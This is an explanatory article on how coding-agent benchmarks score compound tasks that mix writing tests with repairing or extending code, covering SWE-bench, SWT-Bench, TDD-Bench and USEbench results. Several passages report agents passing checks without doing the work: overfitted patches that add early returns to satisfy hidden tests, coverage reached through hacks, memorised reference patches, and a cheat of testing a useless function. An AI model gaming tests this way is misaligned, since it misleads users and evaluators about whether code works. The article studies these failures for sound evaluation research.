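# Evaluating coding agents on tasks that combine writing tests with repairing or extending code

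## What is a compound software task?

A compound software task is a programming job that requires two or more kinds of output, where one output affects another. Usually, an AI system must write tests and also repair or extend the code they exercise. Researchers have mostly evaluated AI systems on one kind of work at a time, either repairing code or writing tests, and each kind has its own scoring rule. Compound tasks are scored using these rules, so this section explains them first.

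### Repositories, patches and agents

A *repository* holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. When users find a bug or want a new feature, they open an *issue*, a written and usually informal report. A developer who works on the issue submits a *pull request*, which bundles the proposed changes for the project's maintainers to review and merge. The changes are written as a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

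*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), the best-known benchmark in this area, uses such records to turn 2,294 resolved issues from 12 popular Python projects into tasks. The issue text averages 195 words. Much of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change, because the codebase averages 438,000 lines and the *reference patch*, the change that the developers accepted, edits about 33.

An *agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits an answer. A model cannot do this alone. Two different programs around it are called a *harness*, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both. The agent harness passes inputs to the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. The evaluation harness sets the tasks, records the runs and grades them. An agent's published score therefore reflects both the model and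 its agent harness. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the agent harness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### Tests before and after a patch

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation that later work has kept. R is the repository in its *base state*, before anyone has worked on the task. R∘X is the repository with patch X applied, and R∘X∘Y is the repository with X applied first, then Y. exec(s, R) is the result of running test s on R, either P (pass) or F (fail). Any error during the run counts as a failure, so a typo in the test can give the same result as a bug in the code.

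Suppose a repository contains a function `average(xs)` that divides the sum of a list by its length. A user reports that it crashes on an empty list. The developers' reference patch, X*, adds two lines at the top of the function, `if not xs:` and `return 0`. Take each line below as a separate test:

```python
assert average([2, 4]) == 3
assert average([]) == 0
assert average([]) is None
```

The first test passes on both R and R∘X*, so it is a *pass-to-pass* test (P→P), which checks that existing behaviour still works. The second crashes with a division by zero on R and passes on R∘X*, so it is a *fail-to-pass* test (F→P), which detects the repair. The third crashes the same way on R and still fails on R∘X*, so it is fail-to-fail. Whoever wrote it guessed that an empty list should give `None`, which was fair given the user's report, but the developers chose 0. A test that required the crash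 would be pass-to-fail.

Real cases can be just as small. OpenAI gives the example of a function in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, that raised an error on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' fail-to-pass test runs the function on that input and compares the result with the correct expression.

### Scoring a repair

To make a task, Jimenez and colleagues ran the pull request's tests on the code before and after the developers' fix. They kept the task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. These tests then serve as the *hidden tests*. The agent gets the issue and the code in its base state, but never sees the hidden tests.

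To score an agent's patch, the evaluation harness restores R, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the current version does this in Docker containers, which keep the software environment the same across machines. The agent *resolves* the task if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. There is no partial credit, so a patch that handled the empty list but broke `average([2, 4])` would get the same score as an empty submission.

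The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test often determines whether the issue counts as fixed. Relying on one test is risky, since OpenAI's reviewers found hidden tests that reject correct patches.

In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, the best result among the models Jimenez and colleagues tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for OpenAI, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* attributes recent gains increasingly to models' exposure to the benchmark during training. Either way, SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are single repairs, no longer distinguishes strong agents well.

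### Scoring a test

Any repair task can become a testing task. Mündler and colleagues kept SWE-bench's issues and base states, asked for tests instead of a patch, and used the reference patch as the measuring instrument. A set of generated tests T succeeds on two conditions:

- at least one test in T is fail-to-pass, and
- exec(s, R∘X*) = P for every test s in T.

If an agent submitted all three assertions about `average`, the set would fail because the `None` assertion still fails after the reference patch is applied. This holds even though the set contains a good fail-to-pass test. The rule is strict because a developer who used that set to check a correct fix would have to reject the fix.

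Meeting both conditions is harder than meeting one. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to 340 tasks in eight programming languages. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, wrote at least one test that failed on the original code in 89.1% of tasks. It wrote a true fail-to-pass test in 79.4% and met the full rule in 65.3%. In roughly one task in seven, then, the agent reproduced the bug but also wrote another test that the correct code fails. The same agent reached 82.5% on Python and 52.5% on C++, so results from Python alone overstate how well it performs across languages.

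Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, examined 435 failing tests by hand to find out why they failed. The tests came from two open-source tools running two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Some tests never ran properly because of an environment error or a wrong file path. Others gave the code an input that did not trigger the bug. Still others ran the right code but asserted the wrong thing, which is the `None` mistake.

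A finer measure is *change coverage*, the share of the lines changed by the reference patch that the generated tests execute. Mündler and colleagues count removed lines when the tests run on R and added lines when they run on R∘X*, and they leave out lines that cannot execute, such as documentation:

change coverage = (removed lines executed + added lines executed) / (all executable removed and added lines)

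For `average`, the patch removes nothing and adds two lines. Submitted one at a time, the three tests score as follows.

| Test | On R | On R∘X* | Change coverage | SWT-Bench verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `average([2, 4]) == 3` | pass | pass | 1/2 | failure |
| `average([]) == 0` | fail | pass | 2/2 | success |
| `average([]) is None` | fail | fail | 2/2 | failure |

Coverage cannot replace the fail-to-pass rule, because the wrong test and the right one execute exactly the same lines. It does show whether a test reaches the changed code and how much of that code a successful test leaves unexecuted.

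Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, combine the two measures. Their benchmark has 449 issues, which they filtered from SWE-bench Verified by running the developers' own tests and discarding cases where those tests did not behave as they should. For each issue the score is a product:

score = failToPass × coverage

The first factor is 1 if at least one test fails on the old code and none fails on the new code. Otherwise it is 0, which makes the score 0 regardless of coverage. A test set that meets this condition and covers 70% of the changed lines scores 0.7. The benchmark's total is the average score over all issues, times 100. Ahmed and colleagues also run only the tests that the agent contributed, whereas the SWT-Bench harness runs the whole test file around them. This seems to make little difference in practice. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback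 for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier test generator, Otter++, had a fail-to-pass rate of 37.0% on both TDD-Bench Verified and the comparable subset of SWT-Bench. The paper's own system raised the rate on TDD-Bench Verified to 63%. The best rate on that benchmark in 2024 was 23.6%, with GPT-4o.

### Several attempts at one task

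Agents behave differently from run to run, and one that fails a task may solve it on the next try. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate the figure for larger k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run the model n times, count the c successes, and compute

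pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the pool are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is consistently too low.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In a benchmark, the hidden answer is used to check this. When Mündler and colleagues tested GPT-4 on test generation, a single attempt succeeded on 9.4% of tasks, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 20.3%. When a selection method had to pick one of the five without seeing the answer, the success rate was 14.1%. A developer with five candidate repairs has no hidden answer either, and a good test is the natural way to choose among them, so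 testing becomes part of the repair task.

### Putting the pieces together

SWE-bench and SWT-Bench both use pull requests in which developers changed both code and tests. SWE-bench scores the code an agent writes and SWT-Bench scores the tests, but neither scores the connection between the two.

Some evidence, though old, suggests that an agent's separate scores for writing tests and repairing code don't predict how it does on the whole. Mündler and colleagues compared the issues that SWE-agent, then running GPT-4, could reproduce with a test against the issues it could repair. Out of 276 issues, it reproduced 44, repaired 50, and did both for only 7. Chance alone would give about 8, so success at one job on a given issue did not help predict success at the other.

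A *primitive task* has one kind of output, such as a repair or a test. A *compound task* needs two or more kinds of output, one of which affects another. Each part of a compound task is a *stage*. The terms "primitive" and "compound" come from *Unified Software Engineering agent as AI Software Engineer* (Applis, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark, USEbench, includes both kinds of task. Compound tasks that combine testing and coding take three main forms.

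In test-then-repair, the agent reads the issue, writes tests T that reproduce the bug, and then writes a patch X. It can run T on the original repository R and on R∘X, but not on R∘X*, because the reference patch X* is hidden. So the only patch it can check T against is its own, and it can check that patch only with T and the tests already in the repository.

In feature development, the agent adds new behaviour and tests for it, with no bug to reproduce. If the feature is a function that does not exist yet, even a poor test that calls it will fail on R, so the failure is much less informative than it is for a bug.

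In the remaining form, the agent continues an unfinished patch. It receives a *partial patch* Y, an earlier attempt that is incomplete or wrong, and works from R∘Y instead of R. It has to find out what Y gets wrong, normally by testing, and then add a patch Z so that R∘Y∘Z passes the hidden tests. It may also abandon Y and return to R. This is a borderline compound task because the final score may depend on the code alone, but the repair still depends on what the agent learns from testing.

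Compound tasks are easy to confuse with the "composite" tasks of *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which join several pieces of implementation work from one repository into a larger assignment. A composite task requires the agent to write more code, but not to produce any other kind of output.

A compound task has a *dependency* between its stages. A later stage depends on an earlier one when the earlier output is part of what the later stage starts from, or part of what determines whether it has succeeded. In the `average` example, say an agent writes the `None` test first, then edits the function until that test passes. The function now returns `None` for an empty list, but the hidden test expects 0, so the repair fails. Both stages are wrong because the agent made one mistake in reading the issue. If it had written the other test, the same coding effort would have produced a correct repair.

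One piece of code can also depend on another. The benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026) gives the agent an ordered series of requests about a single feature, one at a time. In one task the agent first adds `app.run()`, which starts a job, and later `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the job to finish. A fault in the first function can therefore make the second fail.

Developers routinely combine writing tests with changing code. Under test-driven development, they write a test first, watch it fail, and then write code until it passes. The test helps everyone agree on what the code should do before anyone builds it. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues describe how the same test later helps a reviewer decide whether to accept the patch and, once added to the project's test suite, guards against the bug coming back.

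It is harder to say how common the full pattern is. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests, of which 11,407, or about one in eight, passed their filter for merged changes that resolved an issue and changed test files. Many of the others may have failed it only because they had no linked issue.

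## How did USEbench build compound tasks, and how did agents do?

USEbench collects several kinds of software task in one benchmark, so that researchers can run the same agent on repairs, tests and new code. Applis and colleagues released it in June 2025 along with USEagent, an agent they built to handle all these jobs. Many agents at the time followed a workflow designed for one job, but Applis and colleagues argued that an AI software engineer would also have to finish an incomplete patch, add a feature or take over code that someone else wrote. Two of the benchmark's six sets contain compound tasks of this sort.

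### The six sets

The table follows the list that the research group nus-apr publishes with its code in *Unified Software Engineering Benchmark (USE-Bench)*. The first four sets are primitive, and SWETRY and REPOFEAT are compound.

| Set | What the agent must produce | Tasks | Listed rule for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Verified | a repair for an issue | 500 | hidden tests pass |
| SWT | tests for an issue | 298 | tests execute the changed lines |
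| REPOCOD | the body of one method | 200 | hidden tests pass |
| REPOTEST | tests for one method | 173 | tests execute the whole method |
| SWETRY | a repair, given a failed earlier patch | 100 | hidden tests pass |
| REPOFEAT | new code and tests for it | 46 | code coverage |

SWE-Verified is short for SWE-bench Verified, and SWT comes from SWT-Bench. REPOCOD is a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects, and USEbench uses 200 especially hard ones. The agent writes each function from its documentation. The remaining three sets are new.

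Every task has a Docker container, and the same few commands start it, apply a patch and run the code, whichever set the task belongs to. The agent learns what kind of work to do from a task description in ordinary language.

Mündler and colleagues treat the fail-to-pass rule as SWT-Bench's most important measure and report change coverage alongside it, but USEbench uses coverage alone. In USEbench, an agent succeeds if its tests execute every changed line in the developers' patch. The mistaken test from the `average` example, `average([]) is None`, would succeed under this rule, while a correct fail-to-pass test that missed one line of a longer patch would not. A USEbench score on SWT is therefore not comparable with a success rate on SWT-Bench. Applis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach full coverage through various hacks, and they chose the measure for lack of a better one.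 The task counts also differ. USEbench lists 298 tasks from the Lite version of SWT-Bench, but the SWT-Bench paper reports 276 issues in that version.

A SWETRY task, which USEbench also calls a partial fix, starts from a SWE-Verified task and adds a patch from an earlier agent's failed attempt. The creators looked for patches that seemed promising. The agent reads the issue and the patch, which is included as text in the task description, and has to produce code that passes the original hidden tests.

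REPOFEAT, the feature-development set, is by far the smallest of the six sets and the only one in which the agent must deliver both code and tests.

### How USEagent passes work between stages

USEagent grew out of AutoCodeRover, an earlier agent that repairs bugs in a fixed sequence of steps. AutoCodeRover writes a test that reproduces the issue, uses the test's error output to search for the relevant code, and writes a patch. It then reviews the patch and the test together, improving them until it approves the result or runs out of rounds. This sequence doesn't suit other jobs, such as writing tests for an existing method, where there is no bug to reproduce and no patch to review.

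Applis and colleagues therefore turned each step of the workflow into a separate *action*. A language model called the Meta-Agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, for up to 20 rounds. Four actions matter most for compound tasks. Reproduction writes a standalone test for the issue, EditCode changes code or tests, and ExecuteTests runs part of the project's test suite. ReviewPatch checks a patch against a reproduction test and tries to improve it.

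The actions share information through a record called the *task state*:

S = (L_c, L_t, R_exec, DS)

Here L_c lists the relevant places in the code, and L_t lists the relevant tests. R_exec holds the results of running tests against candidate patches. DS, the *diff store*, keeps every patch the agent generates during the run, including patches that add tests.

The diff store lets one stage build on another. ExecuteTests can apply any selection of the stored patches before it runs tests, so the agent can try the same test on the original repository R, on R∘Y and on R∘Y∘Z. EditCode can likewise apply a stored patch before making further changes. In SWETRY, the task state starts empty and Y is in the task description, so the agent has to recreate Y with EditCode before other actions can use it.

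Return to `average`, and suppose that the issue now asks for 0 and that another function, `report(xs)`, calls `average`. An earlier agent noticed the crash in `report` and made `report` skip empty lists. Its patch, Y, is incomplete because `average([])` still crashes. Once Y is in the store, USEagent could finish the repair in four steps:

1. Reproduction writes the test `assert average([]) == 0` and puts it in the diff store.
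2. ExecuteTests applies Y and runs the new test. It still fails with a division by zero, so Y has not fixed the issue.
3. EditCode applies Y, adds the missing lines to `average` and stores the result as a new patch.
4. ExecuteTests runs the new test and the project's existing tests on the patched code. If they pass, the Meta-Agent ends the run and submits the patch.

At step 3 the agent could also leave Y out and edit R directly. The Meta-Agent decides whether to keep Y and which stored patch to submit. If the 20 rounds run out before it submits one, the language model has to pick one of the stored patches as its final answer.

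### Results with a 2024 model

Applis and colleagues compared USEagent with OpenHands CodeActAgent, a general-purpose agent that works through shell commands, Python code and file edits. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from October 2024. Their scores are now outdated, since newer models have come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Set | USEagent, one try | OpenHands, one try | USEagent, five tries | OpenHands, five tries |
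|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Verified | 45.6% | 38.4% | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| SWT | 40.3% | 28.4% | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| REPOCOD | 6.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| REPOTEST | 31.8% | 26.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| SWETRY | 8.0% | 7.0% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Total | 33.3% | 26.8% | 49.5% | 44.1% |

The one-try columns cover 1,271 tasks. The five-try columns give pass@5 on a random sample of 295 of them.

The more general agent did only slightly worse on ordinary repairs than AutoCodeRover, which had scored 46.2% on SWE-Verified with a fixed workflow and the same model. The comparison with OpenHands is a little less conclusive, because the researchers deliberately used its general version. A version specialised for SWE-bench has a higher score on the public leaderboard.

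Some of the low primitive scores include many near misses. On SWT, many of the failed test sets covered more than 90% of the changed lines, and on REPOCOD, many of the failed methods passed most hidden tests but got a few edge cases wrong. On REPOTEST, the failed tests often tried one normal input and then focused on inputs that raise errors, which left parts of the method unexecuted.

On SWETRY, the two agents solved 8 and 7 of 100 tasks on a single try, so they performed about equally. The gap looks much larger with five tries, but the sample is tiny. The percentages fit 23 SWETRY tasks, of which USEagent solved seven and OpenHands two. Even if USEagent solved both of the tasks that OpenHands did, it was ahead on only five. If two equally good agents differed on five tasks, one of them would win all five about once in 16 times.

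USEagent's jump from 8% with one try to 30.4% with five is also less surprising than it looks. If every try had an 8% chance on every task, five tries would succeed on 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%, of tasks. The same calculation gives OpenHands 30%, but it got only 8.7%, which suggests that its repeated attempts mostly failed on the same tasks.

The reported OpenHands total for five tries is 44.1%, but the individual figures average about 40% when weighted by the number of tasks. The USEagent figures are consistent with their reported total.

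### Did the partial patch make things worse?

The bad starting patch probably doesn't account for all of the fall from 45.6% on SWE-Verified to 8% on SWETRY. SWETRY consists of tasks that earlier agents had already failed, and Applis and colleagues stress that these are among the harder tasks in SWE-Verified. An agent would probably do worse on them even without the bad patch.

Measuring the effect of Y requires running the same agent on the same 100 tasks with and without it. The runs without Y should already exist, because USEagent attempted all 500 SWE-Verified tasks, which include the SWETRY tasks, but the paper gives only the totals. Those totals are compatible with very different effects. USEagent solved 8 of the 100 tasks with Y. If it also solved 8 without Y, then Y made no difference on balance. If it solved 25, Y lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points, and if it solved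 3, Y helped. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later made the paired comparison with newer agents, which did markedly worse when they inherited faulty work.

The researchers did look at how USEagent failed on SWETRY, and they describe two main patterns.

Often the agent built on a patch that was in the wrong place. In the `average` example, this would mean repeatedly revising the check in `report`, running the tests after each small edit, and never moving the repair into `average`. Keeping Y is reasonable at first, since the creators chose patches that looked promising, but the agent doesn't reconsider even when the tests keep failing. Applis and colleagues call the missing ability *backtracking*, which means discarding an unpromising attempt and starting again from an earlier point. The diff store would allow this, since the agent can edit the original code without applying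 Y, but USEagent lacked a reliable way to decide when to do so. Applis and colleagues suggest having a reasoning model examine the record of the run and decide whether to go back, or using a search algorithm that explores several approaches.

The agent may also find the inherited patch harder to judge than one it wrote itself, because it did not see how the previous agent arrived at the patch. *Handoff Debt* (2026) later measured the extra work this causes when one agent takes over another's interrupted task.

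In other runs the Meta-Agent stopped too early because it dismissed errors reported by ExecuteTests as irrelevant when they were relevant to the issue. This is an easy mistake to make, since an agent that kept going until every test passed might never finish. According to Mündler and colleagues, an average SWT-Bench task has about five existing tests that fail both before and after the correct patch.

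Comparing test results before and after a partial patch also doesn't show whether a failing test is faulty. A test with an unrelated fault fails on both R and R∘Y, but so does a good test of the reported bug if Y has not repaired it. To tell them apart, the agent has to read the tests and work out what each one checks. Applis and colleagues think that different instructions to the Meta-Agent could reduce early stopping, but runs would be longer and the agent might become too closely tuned to one benchmark. USEagent already cost an average of $3.65 per task.

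The paper gives no count for either pattern, so it is unclear which accounts for more of the 92 failures. A better repair stage would not necessarily help with either, because in both the agent had test results that should have changed what it did next, and it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Scoring the compound tasks

USEbench lists SWETRY as "Test Generation, Program Repair", but only the hidden tests determine the score. An agent that writes no tests still gets full marks if its code is correct. If an agent makes a mistake in the repair, it scores zero, even if it wrote an excellent test and found exactly what was wrong with Y.

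SWETRY differs from the primitive repair set, SWE-Verified, in that the agent also receives a failed attempt. It is still scored as a repair benchmark. Writing tests doesn't distinguish the two sets, because USEagent most often began by writing a reproduction test on SWE-Verified too, even though the task didn't ask for tests.

There is a good argument for scoring it this way. The hidden tests are the same ones that SWE-Verified uses, so researchers can compare a clean start with an inherited start on the same task. A user who hands over an unfinished repair also cares mainly about whether the final code works. But researchers cannot tell from the score whether an agent misjudged Y, wrote a bad test, or understood the problem and got the fix wrong. Applis and colleagues had to examine the runs to identify the failures described above.

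The scoring of REPOFEAT is less clear. The paper's table and the nus-apr list both give code coverage as the criterion, and the list specifies coverage of the newly produced code. The paper's text instead refers to hidden tests and generated tests. The same submission can pass under one of these rules and fail under the other. Suppose the feature is a function `median(xs)`, and the agent writes a version that always returns 0, with a test that expects 0. The test executes every line, so the submission passes on coverage, but it would fail any sensible hidden test. A correct `median` with a test that misses one branch could pass the hidden tests and fall short on coverage.

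The short description in the benchmark's list leaves other scoring rules unclear if the hidden tests and the generated tests both count. The generated tests might have to pass only on the agent's own code, or also on the developers' version of the feature. A submission with correct code and poor tests might get partial credit or none.

REPOFEAT, the one set that asks for both code and tests, has no row in the results table either, so it has no reported score. The five sets in the table add up to 1,271 tasks, and REPOFEAT's 46 would bring the total to 1,317. (nus-apr gives 1,318, although the rows of its own list also sum to 1,317.)

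The closest evidence in the paper comes from REPOCOD, where the agent writes new code but isn't graded on tests. USEagent solved 12 of its 200 tasks, most of them in SymPy, and OpenHands solved 11. In many of the unsolved tasks, the code was mostly correct but missed edge cases that the written description had not always made clear. Applis and colleagues suggest that a future agent might first turn the description into more formal specifications and tests, then write code that satisfies them. That would be a fully compound task, but they did not test it.

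### How many accepted solutions were right?

A patch can pass all the hidden tests and still be wrong. To estimate how often this happened, Applis and colleagues inspected 218 USEagent solutions that had met the success rule for their set. They judged 23 of them (10.5%) to be *overfitted*, meaning that they satisfy the tests without meeting the actual requirement. Such patches usually add an `if` statement that returns early with a particular value.

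The judgement is sometimes hard. For `average`, the correct repair is itself an `if` statement that returns early with a particular value. The researchers decided such cases by how much the solution differed from the developers' reference patch.

Three more solutions appeared to be memorised because they matched the reference patch exactly or contained suspicious content. Another 33 worked but were so odd that developers would probably have rejected them. One of these added a new vector library to xarray, which is itself a vector library. Roughly a quarter of the accepted solutions in the sample had a problem, but only the overfitted ones did not work.

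The overall overfitting rate of 10.5% understates overfitting on the repair tasks, because it includes the testing sets, where the researchers found little. On SWE-Verified alone, the rate was 13.6%. AutoCodeRover had a rate of 31% on SWE-bench in earlier work. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to USEagent's more flexible way of running tests, but the different mix of tasks makes it hard to tell how much. They give no separate rate for SWETRY. If the SWE-Verified rate applied there too, about one of USEagent's eight successes would be wrong.

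Other checks of SWE-bench results also found incorrect patches that passed the tests, at rates that depend on the method. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two of them. Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. Wang and colleagues studied three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that, on average, 7.8% of accepted patches were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.78%). SWETRY takes its issues and hidden tests from SWE-bench Verified, so its tests have the same gaps.

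### Later versions and newer runs

The paper has since appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, according to the citation in *USEagent*, nus-apr's code release for the agent. The release still gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as examples of supported models. The benchmark's page still lists coverage as the rule for REPOFEAT, and the group does not run a leaderboard. In the talk *Agentic AI for Software*, Roychoudhury (2026), one of the paper's authors, includes improving partial fixes among a unified agent's jobs but gives no new scores. None of these sources reports a SWETRY result with a newer model, or any REPOFEAT result.

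## Why is a chained task harder to score than a single one?

A single task is scored against a standard that the agent cannot change. A repair is checked with hidden tests, and a set of tests is checked against a reference patch. In a chained task, the agent writes both the repair and the tests, and the tests can be run on the repair. The result helps the agent while it works, but it is a weak basis for a score because the agent wrote both.

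### The grid of runs

H is the set of hidden tests, T is the set of generated tests and X is the agent's patch. As before, R is the base state and X* is the reference patch. Two sets of tests and three versions of the code make six possible runs. A set passes if all its tests pass and otherwise fails.

| | Base state, R | Agent's patch, R∘X | Reference patch, R∘X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, H | fail, by construction | Is the repair right? | pass, by construction |
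| Generated tests, T | Do the tests detect a problem? | Do the agent's two outputs agree? | Do the tests accept correct code? |

The benchmark's creators select tasks by the results for H on R and on R∘X*, so those two results are known in advance. Each of the other four cells can be a pass or a fail, so a chained task has 16 possible outcomes, compared with two for a repair alone and four for a test set alone.

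SWE-bench and USEbench's SWETRY set score an agent only by running held-out tests on the repository with the agent's patch applied. SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified, as Ahmed and colleagues explain, run the agent's tests only on the original repository and on the repository with the reference patch applied. None of these scores uses the result of running the agent's tests on its own patch, although agents often stop working when those tests pass.

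Besides passing or failing, a run can end without a usable answer, for example because the environment broke. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records such runs as a third result, and the test set gets no credit for either accepting or rejecting the code.

### Three cases

Take this function:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A user files an issue asking for `mean` to return 0 for an empty list and for `None`, both of which currently raise errors. The developers' patch adds `if not values: return 0` at the top of the function. Their hidden tests check that `mean([2, 4])` is 3 and that `mean([])` and `mean(None)` are both 0.

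- **Case A.** The agent overlooks `None`. Its patch adds `if values == []: return 0`, and its test checks that `mean([])` is 0.
- **Case B.** The agent misreads the issue and decides that an empty list should give `None`. Its patch returns `None`, and its test expects `None`.
- **Case C.** The agent writes the same patch as the developers, but its only test checks that `mean([2, 4])` is 3.

| Case | T on R | T on R∘X | T on R∘X* | H on R∘X |
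|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The agent has only two versions of the code, R before the patch and R∘X after it. On these, A and B look exactly like a fully correct submission, since the test fails on R and passes on R∘X. Only C looks suspicious, even though it is the only one with working code.

Here are the verdicts under four scoring rules. "Own tests only" requires T to fail on R and pass on R∘X. "Both required" requires H to pass on R∘X and T to be a valid fail-to-pass set against the reference patch. "Average" gives half a point for each of those last two conditions.

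| Case | Hidden tests only | Own tests only | Both required | Average of the stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Scoring by the agent's own tests gets every case backwards, and it is easy to cheat, since an agent could add a useless function and test that it exists. The hidden tests score the code correctly, but they give A and B the same score, even though A leaves behind a sound test and B leaves one that would reject a correct repair. Requiring both a sound test and working code gives all three cases a zero. Averaging the test and code scores gives A and C the same result, although only C gives the user a working function.

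Publishing the two marks separately, with repair first, is better. A gets (0, 1), B gets (0, 0) and C gets (1, 0). But B's marks still leave out some information. If its patch had returned `None` while its test expected −1, the marks would still be (0, 0), but T would have failed on R∘X and the agent would have had a warning. A benchmark also has to record the result of running T on R∘X to distinguish one mistake made twice from two separate mistakes.

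### What a combined score leaves out

Real runs produce all these patterns. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports on the agent OpenHands, running GPT-5-mini, writing a repair and a test in a single run. The repair was correct on 61.7% of tasks and the test was fail-to-pass on 72.3%. The published percentages are consistent with 433 tasks, divided as follows.

| | Repair right | Repair wrong |
|---|---|---|
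| Test valid | 233 | 80 |
| Test not valid | 34 | 86 |

The same runs would score 61.7% by hidden tests, 53.8% if both stages had to succeed, and 67.0% by the average of the two stages' success rates. In the 80 tasks with a valid test and a wrong repair, the agent stopped after its test passed on its own faulty patch, as in Case A. Case B would fall among the 86 tasks where both stages failed, and Case C among the 34 with an invalid test and a correct repair, though both groups would also include other kinds of failure.

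Nor can a reader recover the joint result from the two separate rates. If r is the share of correct repairs and t the share of valid tests, the share b of tasks with both lies anywhere in this range:

max(0, r + t − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(r, t)

For this agent, b could be anywhere from 34% to 61.7%. If success at one stage were independent of success at the other, b would be r × t, or 44.6%. The actual figure is higher because the two stages tend to fail on the same tasks. Both outputs were wrong on 19.9% of tasks, 1.87 times the 10.6% expected by chance.

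*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* attributes the clustering to a shared misreading of the issue, as in Case B. That is plausible, but difficulty could produce the same pattern, since an agent that never finds the relevant code will probably fail at both jobs. Checking whether T passed on R∘X would help only a little in telling these explanations apart, because an agent that keeps editing until its test passes will end with a passing test in either case. In the older SWE-agent data from Mündler and colleagues, testing and repair both succeeded about as often as chance predicts, but far fewer attempts succeeded in that data.

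### Partial credit for a repair

A benchmark can also give partial credit within the repair stage. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, uses the share of fail-to-pass tests repaired:

share repaired = fail-to-pass tests that now pass / all fail-to-pass tests

In Lewis's example of a task with ten such tests, a patch that makes seven pass scores 0.70, but the task remains unresolved because three still fail. In the `mean` example, A scores 1/2, B scores 0/2 and C scores 2/2. These scores distinguish A from B, which the hidden tests alone did not.

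However, the measure leaves out the pass-to-pass tests. Suppose an agent replaced the body of `mean` with `return 0`. Both fail-to-pass tests would pass and the share repaired would be 1.0, yet the function would no longer compute a mean. Lewis also reports complete solutions, which must preserve the existing behaviour.

The score also depends on how the developers divided their tests. If they had put the checks for `[]` and `None` into one test function, A would score 0 instead of 1/2 for the same code. Since the median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, partial credit is often no different from all-or-nothing scoring. Lewis also assigns a zero when the evaluation returned no fail-to-pass tests to count, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the code failed those tests.

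An average score over many tasks can rise even when the agent finishes no more of them. Lewis ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under two configurations of one agent harness. The first kept the full record of the run in the model's context, while the second shortened old command output and interrupted the model when it repeated itself. On 183 tasks from the benchmark FeatureBench, with ample room for the record, the average share repaired was 23.9% under the first configuration and 30.7% under the second, but the model completed five tasks under each.

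A developer who plans to finish the work by hand may well prefer the patches that repaired more, but those patches don't help someone who wants to merge a patch as it stands. The two measures can also agree. When Lewis restricted the model to a small context window on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the shortened record raised the average share from 28% to 49% and the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

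### A valid test may still be too weak

In Case A, the test gets full marks under the fail-to-pass rule even though it lacks the check for `None` that would have caught the faulty patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* calls such a test *lax* because it detects the bug but also accepts wrong repairs. A *rigorous* test detects the bug and rejects most wrong repairs. A *misaligned* test rejects the reference patch, as in Case B.

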